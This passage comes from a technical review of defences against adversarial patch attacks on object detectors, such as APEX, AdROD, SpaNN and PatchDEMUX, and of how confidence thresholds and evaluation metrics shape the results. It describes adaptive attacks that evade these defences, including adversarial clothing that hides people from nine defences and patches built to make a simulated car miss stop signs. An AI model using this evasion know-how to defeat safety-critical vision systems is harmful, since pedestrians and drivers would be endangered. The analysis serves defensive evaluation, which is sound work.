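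Because the cut-off is a percentile, it marks about 15% of the crop's pixels whether or not there is a patch, so a later step must protect clean images. SAM divides the crop into segments, and APEX erases a segment only if more than 70% of it lies in the marked area. A patterned shirt could still meet that test if it were the most unusual thing in the crop. Finally, APEX enlarges the mask slightly and fills it by continuing the surrounding structure.

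The low confidence threshold limits which patches APEX can find. In a preliminary test on COCO, 81% of people got a box at a threshold of 0.1, and 94% did at 0.025. Wang and colleagues kept 0.1 to save time. If an attack pushes a person's score below 0.1, APEX makes no crop for that person and does not check the patch unless it falls inside another crop. APEX could therefore miss the patches used in the strongest hiding attacks.

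Wang and colleagues tested APEX on COCO, INRIA Person and a set of infrared images, with eight attacks and five detectors. They report high recall with low false positives, but the recall is high only compared with older defences. APEX found more patches than SAC, Jedi or PAD under every attack, but still missed between 18% and 38% of them.

They also switched off each map in turn, which shows how the two patch errors affect the detector. The figures (%) appear to be for Faster R-CNN with one attack of each type. The last column gives mAP after the defence.

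| Patch type | Maps in use | Patches found | Images with false patches | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like | Blur only | 93.7 | 24.0 | 80.2 |
| Noise-like | Both | 82.4 | 5.6 | 88.5 |
| Noise-like | Edges only | 61.9 | 1.3 | 71.4 |
| Natural-looking | Blur only | 76.2 | 32.8 | 72.1 |
| Natural-looking | Both | 67.8 | 11.5 | 77.2 |
| Natural-looking | Edges only | 53.6 | 6.0 | 67.9 |
| Infrared | Blur only | 68.2 | 35.9 | 56.9 |
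| Infrared | Both | 66.4 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Infrared | Edges only | 60.1 | 12.6 | 58.7 |

For all three patch types, the version that found the most patches did not give the highest mAP. Against noise-like patches, the blur map alone found 11 more patches in every 100 than both maps together, but its mAP was eight points lower. Against infrared patches, the blur map alone gave a lower mAP than the edge map, which missed more patches but had about a third as many images with falsely detected patches.

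The false-patch rates may understate the harm. Wang and colleagues count a false patch only if the wrongly marked area exceeds a set share of the image, and the lowest share they use is 1%. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, that is about 41 by 41 pixels. Nearly half of COCO objects are smaller than that, so APEX could erase one completely without the error counting as a false patch.

Images with naturally busy patterns are harder for APEX. On abstract paintings of people, it found 78.4% of the patches and had a false-positive rate of 27.5%, with many of the errors on faces. Wang and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on volunteers in different clothes. The attack succeeded in 4.0% of cases with black clothing, 6.3% with stripes and 7.0% with checks. These low rates come from people carrying a patch, so they do not show how often APEX would erase a checked shirt on someone without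 one.

APEX takes about seven to nine seconds per image on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a moving car unless the work is split across many processors.

### Whether to grade the mask or the detector

A mask can be inaccurate and still stop the attack. Suppose a patch of 1,000 pixels hides a person from the detector. One defence erases the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of empty sky. Its mask has an IoU of only 0.25 with the patch, but the detector can now find the person. Another defence erases 800 pixels of the patch and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.8. If the remaining 200 pixels are enough to fool the detector, it still misses the person.

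The benchmark compares 11 defences by their effect on detection, across 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The researchers made 94 patches and applied each to 1,000 images from INRIA Person and COCO, which gave 94,000 attacked images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person.

They conclude that AP for the attacked object is a better guide to how well a defence works than the accuracy of its mask. In the clearest example, noted earlier, NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet stopped attacks best even though its masks were only average. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches, while NutNet looks for parts of the image that a network trained on clean pictures cannot reproduce well.

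Unsurprisingly, AP tracks how well a defence works. The researchers judge defences by how often the attack still succeeds, and both that rate and AP depend on whether the detector finds the person. The warning about mask accuracy is more useful.

AP on attacked images is also not enough for choosing a defence, because it doesn't measure the harm from false patches on clean images. The table gives AP for people (%), averaged over the 11 detectors.

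| Defence | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 92.7 |

NutNet's AP is 0.6 points higher than NAPGuard's on attacked images and 3.3 points lower on clean ones. If every point of AP is equally valuable, NutNet is the better choice only when more than about 85% of images are attacked. An operator who worries most about the worst case might still prefer NutNet, because its lowest AP across the detectors and attacks was 55.8%, compared with 46.9% for NAPGuard.

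The benchmark's high ranking for NutNet seems to conflict with the flower-patch test, in which NutNet made detection worse. The attacks' different strengths could explain both results. The benchmark's patches cut AP to about 31%, so erasing them brought a large gain even if NutNet also erased some real content. The flower patch left AP at 80% or more, so erasing it could bring only a much smaller gain.

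Wrongly marking things as patches can also do more harm outside digital tests. PAD beat many other defences on digital images but did worse than them against printed patches. It removed the printed patches but also tended to mark people as patches, so the detector missed those people.

None of these comparisons shows how a defence performs against an attacker who designs patches to evade it. SpaNN has the same problem, which the next section covers.

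### Recovering objects across video frames

If a defence misses the patch in a single image, it has no other evidence that an object is there. In video, the detector may have found the object before the patch took effect. Wu and colleagues use these earlier detections in AdROD, which erases nothing. Its on-demand version tracks each detected object and predicts where it should appear in the next frame. An object that drives away or passes behind something usually shrinks first, so if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD uses other detectors to look for it.

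AdROD runs up to ten randomly altered versions of the original detector in turn. Each has small changes to its weights and works on an image whose nearby pixels are shuffled to match, so a patch that works against one version often fails against another. AdROD accepts a box only if it matches the predicted position of a missing object. This risks spurious boxes only at those positions, whereas a lower confidence threshold risks them anywhere in the image.

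In an outdoor test, a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 metres and in all frames at 4 to 8 metres. On-demand AdROD reduced the average success rate over all distances to 5.8%. A second test used a different vehicle, travelling at 20 km/h, and a wider-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. AdROD then cut the success rates of two patches by only about half, from 75.9% and 71.9% to about 34% each. The method helps outdoors, but how well it works depends on the camera and how the vehicle approaches the sign.

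The waiting time is another threshold to tune. In the first outdoor test, reacting after one missing frame lowered the attack's success rate to 3.3%, but the extra detectors then ran almost every time the main detector momentarily lost an object through ordinary error. Waiting for five frames raised the success rate to 7.9%. With a three-frame wait, AdROD adds about 3% to the detector's running time when nothing is missing, and under attack it takes about five times as long as the detector alone.

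Waiting matters more at higher speeds. In a driving simulator, a car with on-demand AdROD never missed a patched stop sign at speeds up to 35 km/h, but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, when it had fewer frames in which to detect the sign and start tracking it. A version of AdROD that runs all ten extra detectors on every frame missed none at 40 km/h, but takes about 13 times as long as a single detector.

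Tracking cannot recover an object that the detector has never found, and AdROD does not address fabricated objects. But it might help when an erasing defence mistakes something harmless for a patch. If the defence suddenly erased a pedestrian's shirt, the tracker would detect the loss, and the extra detectors could search the original image instead of the repaired one. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination.

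## Whether a threshold fixed in advance holds under attack

Every defence described so far depends on at least one setting chosen before the attack, such as the detector's confidence threshold, DetectorGuard's binarisation threshold, or the number of frames AdROD waits before it looks for a missing object. Operators usually tune these settings on clean images or existing attacks.

A threshold fixed in advance can fail in two ways. An attack designed without regard to it may still shift scores enough to make the errors unacceptable, or an attacker who knows the threshold may design the attack around it. A threshold that holds up well against the first kind of attack can still fail completely against the second.

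### How attack success changes with the confidence threshold

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* gives the most direct recent evidence on attacks that ignore the threshold. The researchers had full access to 11 models and trained a separate patch against each one to lower its strongest response to a person, without using any confidence threshold. They then added the patches digitally to 331 photographs, each showing one person. The patches used printable colours but were never printed.

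Six of the models have a confidence threshold. The tables give the attack's success rate, the percentage of people for whom the detector reports no box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The first table covers detectors with a fixed list of classes.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
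| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 |

The second covers detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. Operators normally run these at lower thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

The patch succeeds more often at higher thresholds on all six detectors, but the size of the increase varies widely. On YOLO11s, the patch defeats two thirds of detections even at 0.1, so no threshold in the table would prevent most of the damage. On Grounding DINO Tiny, the patch leaves most people with a score between 0.1 and 0.4, so the detector would miss about four people in five at a threshold of 0.4, compared with about one in twenty at 0.1.

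### Which people the success rate counts

These rates include only images where the detector still found the person when a plain grey patch replaced the adversarial one. The researchers ran this test, with a grey patch of the same size in the same place, because any patch covers part of the body.

The detector finds fewer people with grey patches as the threshold rises. Suppose that, of 100 such people, 60 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.4, and that an adversarial patch lowers the first group to 0.55 and the second to 0.05.

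| Threshold | Found with grey patch | Of these, missed with adversarial patch | Success rate | All people missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 40 |

Raising the threshold makes the attack look harmless, even though the detector misses the same 40 people. The calculation now excludes the weakly detected people because the detector misses them even without an attack. If the researchers drew a new set of images at each threshold, the attack's success rate could therefore have fallen as the threshold rose, so its increase on all six detectors is a real finding.

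If the researchers instead fixed the set once, the rate could never fall as the threshold rose, because a higher threshold only removes boxes. Only the size of the change would then be informative. Some of the increase above a detector's usual threshold would also come from people the detector would have missed behind the grey patch. The researchers do not say which procedure they used.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes images in which the detector reports no person before the attack. It also follows a common practice of treating the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer. Under either rule, changing the threshold changes which objects can count as hidden by the attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

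### Why the table does not favour a low threshold

The researchers gave a detector credit if any of its boxes fitted the person, and did not count the spurious boxes at each threshold. A detector that covered every image with thousands of boxes could therefore have an attack success rate of zero. Lowering the threshold cannot worsen a detector's score on this measure, so the tables do not show that 0.1 is a better setting than 0.4.

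A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. If the set of images stayed the same, lowering Grounding DINO Tiny's threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would recover 59 of every 100 people under attack. If a miss counts nine times as much as a spurious box, the change would be worthwhile on attacked images as long as it added fewer than about 5.3 spurious boxes per image. For YOLO11s, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would recover only 11 of every 100 people, and the limit would be one added spurious box per image.

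But the operator has to use the same threshold when there is no attack. If one image in 1,000 is under attack, the benefit of a lower threshold for Grounding DINO Tiny offsets only one spurious box in every 190 images, not counting any people it also recovers on clean images. A threshold of 0.1 would almost certainly add more spurious boxes than that.

In the evaluation, the researchers sorted the attack's successes by what the detector reported instead, which gives some information about spurious boxes at each detector's usual threshold. On YOLO11s, the patch succeeded on 78.3% of images, and in nearly all of these the detector reported no box. On Grounding DINO Base, the patch succeeded on 54.9% of images. The detector reported no box on 29.9% of images and put a box in the wrong place, sometimes on the patch itself, on the other 25%.

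Lowering the threshold would not remove those misplaced boxes, since any box that passes 0.3 also passes 0.1. If the set of images stayed the same, about a quarter of attacked images would still contain a spurious box at 0.1, even though the success rate in the table at that threshold is only 3.6%. The lower threshold adds a correct box but keeps the wrong one, and a program that picks the highest-scoring box would still pick the wrong one.

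### The same threshold on different images

A threshold that performs acceptably against a patch on one set of images may not do so on another. The researchers tested the same patches, at the same usual thresholds, on 999 street photographs taken from moving vehicles. The patches' success rate fell from 65.3% to 38.7% against YOLO26s but rose from 61.9% to 80.4% against RT-DETRv2. Even without patches, both detectors found fewer people in the street photographs than in the first set. An operator could not have predicted the size or even the direction of the change in success rate from the first set of images.

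The other five models in the evaluation are vision-language models, which answer a text request with the coordinates of a box. They give no confidence score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust, but the wording of the request has a similar effect. The patch trained against MiniCPM-V 4.6, one of the five, succeeded on 9.2% of images with the wording used in training and on 42.7% with another wording of the same request. An operator who tested only the training wording would have thought the model much safer than it was.

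### An attack that runs until the threshold gives way

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes an attack that takes the threshold into account. The attack alters the pixels inside each reported box in small steps, runs the detector again after each step, and stops once the detector reports nothing.

In one example, YOLOv8 reported no objects after 90 attack steps at a confidence threshold of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 kept some boxes in the output, but they were inaccurate from about the 75th step. In a second image, where the boxes of a person and an orange overlapped, the attack needed about 580 steps to succeed at 0.50.

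These are single images, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. In a broader comparison across five sizes of YOLOv8, the attack had to distort images more at lower thresholds to reach the same success rate. Lowering the threshold therefore helps, because heavier distortion is easier to notice. But unless something else limits the distortion, this attack can continue until the scores fall below whatever threshold the operator has chosen.

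### Why many cut-offs are harder to evade than one

SpaNN tries to deal with attackers of this kind by binarising a detector's early features at 20 different cut-offs to look for patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues first measured how well a single cut-off separates clean images from attacked ones. They counted the points in an early feature map whose activation exceeded a given share of the map's maximum. The counts for clean and attacked images differed at some cut-offs and overlapped at others, and the useful cut-offs varied between datasets.

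A patch often contains the strongest activation in the image. Each cut-off is a share of the maximum, so a stronger maximum raises every cut-off, and the rest of the scene drops out of the binary map at a smaller share. The counts below are invented to illustrate this.

| Image | Points above 30% of maximum | Above 50% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 60 | 15 |
| With a patch | 120 | 60 | 25 |

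A defence that counts points only at 50% cannot distinguish these images. An attacker who knows the defence uses 50% can adjust the patch until the two counts match at that level, and does not need to make the image look normal at 30% or 70%.

An attacker has to reproduce the whole curve to match a clean image at 20 cut-offs. SpaNN measures how the points cluster as well as how many there are, so the attacker would have to match both. Sixty points scattered over a street scene form few or no clusters, while 60 points inside a patch may form one dense block. A patch needs strong, concentrated activations to disrupt the detector, so making it resemble an ordinary scene at every cut-off should make it less effective.

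However, the attacker doesn't have to make all 80 measurements look normal. SpaNN's neural network combines them into one score, and the operator still has to choose the score above which SpaNN raises an alarm. An attack that keeps the score below this cut-off evades SpaNN, even if some measurements look odd. This cut-off is harder to target than the one it replaces.

### How often SpaNN is wrong

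Moving the final threshold trades missed patches against false alarms. Byrd Victorica and colleagues plot this trade-off as curves and give exact figures only for accuracy, the share of clean and attacked images that SpaNN classifies correctly. When the patch disrupted detection, accuracy was 90.2% on INRIA Person and 86.1% on PASCAL VOC. When it did not, accuracy was 92.1% on INRIA Person and 84.8% on PASCAL VOC.

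The test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so these accuracy figures limit the false-alarm rate but don't determine it. At 86.1% accuracy, the share of patches missed and the share of clean images wrongly flagged must add up to about 28%. SpaNN might flag no clean images and miss 28% of the patches, or it might make each error about 14% of the time. In the second case, it would raise a false alarm on about one clean image in seven, which few operators could tolerate if attacks were rare.

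Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers report each method's accuracy at its best setting, while an operator has to choose the setting before seeing the attack. The INRIA result is also based on only about 66 attacked images, because the test patch disrupted detection in 23% of the 288 photographs.

SpaNN's results also depend on the patches used to train it. On VOC it correctly classified 95.7% of images when the attack was of the type used in training, but only about 85% with a more natural-looking patch that it had not seen. When it was trained on clean images alone, these figures were 84.2% and 71.7%. SpaNN replaces much of the work of tuning a threshold with training the network, which must be repeated for each new setting. The researchers describe this need for retraining as its main limitation.

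### Testing SpaNN against an attacker who knows it

In the test of an informed attacker described earlier, Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven weightings of the attacker's two aims, hiding people and lowering SpaNN's score, and trained five patches for each weighting. The patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect the patches.

This result offers limited reassurance because the researchers measured the two effects separately. An operator needs to know how often the patch both hides people and evades SpaNN in the same image, which neither curve shows. Suppose that, at some weighting, the patch hides people in 30% of images and SpaNN misses the patch in 30% of images. The attacker could then achieve both in anywhere from 0% to 30% of images, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

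The strength of the attack is also unclear. Attackers normally follow the gradient of the score they want to change. Binarising makes this difficult because a slight change in an activation usually leaves its binary value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Clustering causes a similar problem. An attacker can replace both steps with smooth approximations, but the researchers do not say whether they did. If they had little useful information about how to change SpaNN's score, a better attack might do considerably more damage.

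The same patches often evaded other defences, even though the researchers had not designed them to. Detection rates for Themis and Jedi, which rely on more conventional cut-offs, were well below those their original papers reported for attackers who knew the defence. This supports the argument against single cut-offs and suggests that the earlier tests used weak attacks.

### What informed attacks do to other defences

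*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine uncertified defences against attacks adapted to each. The researchers plot the results without exact values and conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to evade, while PAD was largely unaffected. NutNet had been the best at stopping ordinary attacks and DIFFender among the worst, but NutNet was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

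They suggest two reasons why some defences held up. PAD relies on a large segmentation model and DIFFender on a process with random steps, and both make it hard to calculate how to change the patch. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that effective patches tend to share, such as unusually complex texture, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch.

A defence that relies on a property the attack needs gives much better grounds for confidence than one that holds only because its gradients are hard to compute. An attacker with more computing power or a better approximation may still defeat the latter. A defence based on a property the attack needs would be difficult to evade with any search method, but only if the attack really does depend on that property. The evidence on Jedi is mixed. It held up in this benchmark, but it lost much of its ability to detect the patches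 designed to evade SpaNN and did badly in a test with clothing.

### Clothing that defeated nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine defences against people wearing clothes with adversarial patterns. The defences included filters that erase suspicious regions, limits on internal features, and adversarial training against faint noise. Most were designed for much smaller patches.

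The researchers designed one set of clothes against an undefended Faster R-CNN and two of the nine defended versions. In tests with a real camera, the clothes hid their wearers in 96% of images when the detector had no defence and in at least 65% with any of the nine defences. The researchers used no information about the other seven defences, yet the clothes hid their wearers from those versions in 70% to 96% of images. Keeping a defence's settings secret would therefore have given little protection.

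The results for the adversarially trained detector show most clearly why the two kinds of test should be kept separate. Clothes designed against the undefended detector hid people from the trained one in only 5% of images, so a developer who ran only that test would have reported a nearly complete defence. When the clothes were designed against the trained detector itself, they hid people in 77% of images.

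Zhang and colleagues counted a person as hidden if no correct box scored above 0.5, so the camera tests do not show whether a lower threshold would have helped. Their simulated tests suggest it would not have helped much, because average precision, which covers a wide range of thresholds, was at most 17% against the same pattern whichever defence was used, and below 4% with most defences.

PBCAT, which trains on patches as well as faint noise, gave Faster R-CNN much better protection against two other clothing patterns. None of the nine defences in this study had received comparable training, so the results do not show that every defence fails against clothing. NAPGuard, the most accurate patch finder in the benchmark, did not change the success rate of any of the four sets of clothes that the researchers made.

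### How a proof differs from a test

A test shows only that the attacks tried in it failed. Even if PAD withstands an adaptive attack, an attacker might later find a better one, and the operator would have no warning. The proofs behind DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker cover every possible patch within a stated limit, so knowing the thresholds does not help an attacker hide a certified object with such a patch.

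The operator's choice of thresholds still affects how many objects have this protection. SpaNN and the patch-erasing defences can't offer it for any object.

Both systems' guarantees, however, apply only to patches of bounded size, and clothing can cover most of the body. To remove its effect, ObjectSeeker would have to black out nearly all of the person, leaving too little for the detector to recognise. Most objects also lack a certificate even against the patches the proofs cover. For these objects, an operator has only test results, and an attacker who knows the thresholds may be able to exploit them.

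Certified recall can also change with the images, much as attack success did on the street photographs, because each certificate applies only to one labelled object in one image. If ObjectSeeker certifies 18% of objects in a test set, the share at a busy crossing at night could be much lower, because people who are hard to see in the full image are even harder to recognise when part of it is masked. An operator cannot measure this share in the field, since certification requires someone to mark the real objects first. The operator therefore still needs representative labelled images to estimate it.

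## Which error costs more, and which measures show it

Whether a threshold is good enough under attack depends on which errors the operator most needs to avoid. Most research on attacks treats missed objects as the main danger and uses measures that count them. Spurious boxes can do comparable harm in some applications, but several of these measures don't count them.

### The case for putting misses first

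Xiang and Mittal designed DetectorGuard to prevent misses. They divide detection into two steps, finding an object and then naming it, and argue that the second step cannot help if an attack defeats the first. A car may crash into an oncoming vehicle it fails to detect, but it can still stop if it only gives the vehicle the wrong label. The classifier they suggest for correcting labels also needs a detected box as input. They add that missing a large nearby object is much more serious than missing a small distant one.

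This argument assumes that the car stops for any box in its path, whatever the label. That assumption makes wrong labels fairly harmless, but it makes spurious boxes more harmful, because the car will also stop for a box on empty road.

### How spurious boxes cause harm

A car that brakes for a spurious detection delays its passengers, and the driver behind may hit it. In surveillance, spurious alarms can also cause misses by making guards less attentive. Suppose guards respond to 95% of alarms when they get five a day, but to only half when they get 200. If lowering the threshold causes that increase in alarms and raises the share of intruders detected from 80% to 95%, the share that guards respond to falls from 76% to about 48%.

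Large numbers of false boxes can also slow the detector. In the Underload test, it ran at 13 frames a second under attack and 43 after retraining. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.0 metre between frames at the slower rate and 0.3 metres at the faster one. Nguyen and colleagues give 10 frames a second as the minimum for monitoring traffic, so the slowdown in that test probably matters less than the false boxes themselves.

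### Who bears each error

The person who sets the threshold is often harmed by only one of the two errors. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) lists traffic, video surveillance and retail checkout among the uses of systems that recognise several objects at once. In each of these uses, missed and spurious detections harm different people.

| Use | Missed object | Spurious object |
|---|---|---|
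| Driving | The car may hit a pedestrian or another vehicle | Passengers lose time, and the driver behind may hit the car |
| Surveillance | People and property on the site lose protection | Guards waste time, and an innocent person may face questioning |
| Checkout | The shop loses the price of an item | The customer pays for an item they did not take |

At a checkout, the two errors cost about the same, so the cost rule described earlier gives a threshold near 0.5. A shop that counts only its own losses would set a lower threshold and overcharge its customers more often. In driving, the incentive may favor a higher threshold, because passengers notice every needless stop, while many of the people at risk from a miss are outside the car.

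Attackers also differ in which error they want. A thief or an intruder benefits from a miss and has little reason to create false boxes, except as a distraction. Someone who wants to stop a car or discredit an alarm system benefits from spurious boxes, and a defence against hiding attacks may give the operator no protection against these.

### How tracking changes the cost

A car or camera system rarely acts on a single frame. It usually tracks objects across frames, as AdROD does. If the tracker accepts a new object after three consecutive detections and drops a known one after five consecutive misses, it keeps a known object when the detector misses it for one frame and ignores a false box that appears in only one frame.

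If a detector misses a known object in 60% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it in all five frames of a given run is about 8%. A false box with an independent 10% chance of appearing in each frame has a 0.1% chance of appearing in all three frames of a given run. But if an attack causes the same error in every frame, the tracker drops the real object or accepts the false one.

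Like AdROD's waiting time, these frame counts are thresholds. Requiring more detections before accepting an object filters out more false boxes but delays the response to real ones. At 10 frames a second and 30 mph, three frames take 0.3 seconds, and the car travels 4 metres in that time. If the tracker keeps undetected objects for longer, it can follow real ones through longer runs of misses, but any false object it has accepted also lasts longer. Nguyen and colleagues say two or three frames a second are enough for monitoring people who walk through an area. At two frames a second, five missed frames last 2.5 seconds, so the same settings have a different effect on a security camera than on a car.

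*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also counts how many consecutive frames an attack succeeds in as a car approaches a patch, because the average success rate does not show how long an attack's effects last. It samples only 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart, so a run of successes could miss brief detections between samples that would be enough for a tracker to keep following the object.

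### Attacks tested on the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether patches that hide stop signs from detectors make a car drive past the signs. They placed printed signs at the roadside, filmed them along the direction of travel from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found each sign. In a driving simulator, they then randomly dropped stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a route planner and speed control, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

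Across five combinations of attack and detector, the average attack success rate was about 45%, and the highest was 71.2%. The car never passed the stop line. The tracker always picked up the sign while the car still had room to stop. For example, a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

The measured detection rates also show that the patch contributed little to the highest success rate. These are the rates (%) for YOLOv2, the detector used in that test.

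| Distance in metres | Ordinary sign | Sign with patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25–45 | 0 | 0 |

The reported 71.2% is the average miss rate over the nine distance bands, four of which lie beyond 25 metres. The same average for the ordinary sign is 66.4%, so the patch added only about five percentage points. Its largest effect came in the last metre, when it was far too late to brake.

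*AdvScene* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting "attack gain" for each viewing condition, which separates the failures the patch adds from those that occur without it. Attack gain would have shown that the patch did nothing to hide the sign at 10 to 20 metres, where it needed to work.

No car ran a stop sign, but there were only 30 runs per attack, so a true violation rate of up to about 10% could have produced the same result. Dropping detections at random also spreads out the misses, which makes them easier for a tracker to bridge. Under a real patch, successive frames look alike, so misses would probably last for more consecutive frames.

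Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole system. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches for a mix of sign sizes unlike what an approaching camera sees, and had ignored how the car tracks signs and brakes. Correcting both problems raised the violation rate by about 70%, which must mean percentage points because the rate started at zero. Tracking therefore protected the car much less against an attack designed to account for it than against the earlier ones.

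Attacks that create spurious objects can also succeed against the detector without changing how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patches that pedestrians use to make a car detect a stop sign. On the model used to build the attack, a patch on a picture of a camellia succeeded 32.6% of the time, against 0.7% for the picture alone. In driving tests with a patch present, the system reported an average of 18.2 stop signs and 3.5 pedestrians in one scenario, and 11.4 and 4.2 in another. But a single pedestrian's patch never made the car stop in ten runs.

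With only ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 25%. When two pedestrians both had patches, the attack appears to have succeeded in half the runs in one setting and in none in the other. Even without an attack, the driving system was cautious near junctions, so slowing down there is not evidence that a patch worked.

The position of a false object affects how much harm it does. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) passed the output of two three-dimensional detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, to a program that scored driving safety. Changes in detection precision under attack did not match changes in safety. False objects were easier to create at the roadside, where they greatly reduced precision but had little effect on driving. A single false object in the car's lane could have little effect on precision but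 a large effect on driving.

Few researchers have tested attacks on a complete driving system. *AD²* (2026) reports that attacks on perception severely affected recent driving systems in a simulator where the car's actions change what it sees next. It also notes that very little of this testing has covered systems that go directly from camera images to driving decisions.

### Two detectors with the same average precision

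Average precision (AP) covers every confidence threshold, so two detectors with the same AP can miss very different numbers of objects at the same precision.

Suppose a test set contains 300 objects. Detector A has a precision of 0.8 until it has found 40% of them, and then 0.6 until it has found them all. Detector B has a precision of 0.8 until it has found 60%, and then 0.5. Both have an AP of 0.68:

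A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

| Threshold | Detector | Found | Spurious | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest with a precision of 0.8 | A | 120 | 30 | 180 |
| Lowest with a precision of 0.8 | B | 180 | 45 | 120 |
| Low enough to find every object | A | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Low enough to find every object | B | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Detector B misses 60 fewer objects than detector A at a precision of 0.8, but A reports 100 fewer spurious boxes when the operator needs to find every object. An operator can't choose between them by AP, but the choice is clear once the operator knows which threshold the system will use.

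AP is still useful to researchers who do not know how others will use a detector, because it is not tied to one confidence threshold. But an operator who has already chosen a threshold needs the numbers of missed objects and spurious boxes at that threshold, with and without an attack.

### What other measures leave out

The table compares AP with three alternatives.

| Measure | What the evaluator fixes | What it leaves out |
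|---|---|---|
| AP | No single threshold | The number of each error at the operator's threshold |
| Attack success rate for hiding | One confidence threshold | Spurious boxes |
| Miss rate at fixed false positives per image | Number of spurious boxes | Any rise in spurious boxes at the operator's threshold |
| Certified recall at fixed clean recall | Share of objects found on clean images | Spurious boxes, with or without an attack |

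Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. Suppose an attack hides four of the five pedestrians in an image. Counted per object, its success rate is 80%. Nguyen and colleagues describe a measure that counts an image as a success only if every box disappears, so by that measure the attack fails. Cao and colleagues also score whole images, but they consider one undetected pedestrian enough to raise a safety concern, so the attack would succeed by their measure. They count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps them at all. Under the usual rule, a box with an IoU of 0.4 would count as a miss, even though a car might well brake for it.

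The miss rate at a fixed number of false positives per image comes closest to what an operator needs, but it can mislead if the evaluator resets the threshold on attacked images. In the ten-object image from earlier sections, a threshold of 0.5 gives one spurious box and four misses. If an attack adds ten spurious boxes with scores of 0.97, an evaluator who still allows only one must raise the threshold above 0.97, and the detector then misses all ten objects. The operator, whose threshold is still 0.5, gets 11 spurious boxes and the same four misses.

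If the attack instead halves the scores of the true boxes, resetting the threshold makes the attack look milder. With the threshold just above 0.45, the detector still produces one spurious box and finds two of the ten objects, so the evaluator reports eight misses, while an operator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 misses all ten. Reporting both missed and spurious detections at the threshold chosen on clean images would avoid both problems.

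Defences can be compared on misses by their certified recall at a fixed clean recall, because the base detectors then find the same share of objects without an attack. But if two detectors each find 800 of 1,000 objects, one could report 100 spurious boxes and the other 800. Xiang and Mittal also report the false alert rate, which counts images where DetectorGuard raises an alert by mistake but not the spurious boxes it outputs.

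### Certifying both errors

PatchDEMUX limits both kinds of error by reporting only which classes are present in an image, not where the objects are. On COCO, it makes 80 yes-or-no decisions per image, so there is a finite list of correct "no" decisions and a program can certify each one, whereas a detector has no such list of possible false boxes.

PatchDEMUX applies an existing defence, PatchCleanser, to each class separately. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one will completely cover any patch up to a chosen size. If the classifier gives the right answer for a class under every pair of masks, no single patch of that size can change the answer. Jacob and colleagues then calculate two limits:

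certified precision = guaranteed labels / (guaranteed labels + absent classes without a guarantee)

certified recall = guaranteed labels / (guaranteed labels + present classes without a guarantee)

Here a "guaranteed label" is a class that is present and that no permitted patch can remove.

Adding false labels lowers ordinary precision but leaves recall unchanged, while removing correct labels lowers recall and can also lower precision. Suppose an image contains five classes, and the classifier reports four of them and one that is absent. Precision and recall are both 0.8. If an attack adds three more false labels, precision falls to 0.5 and recall stays at 0.8. If it instead removes three correct labels, precision also falls to 0.5, but recall falls to 0.2.

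On COCO, Jacob and colleagues compared attacks that add labels with attacks that remove them. They placed a patch covering about 2% of the image where it could add or remove the most labels. All figures are percentages.

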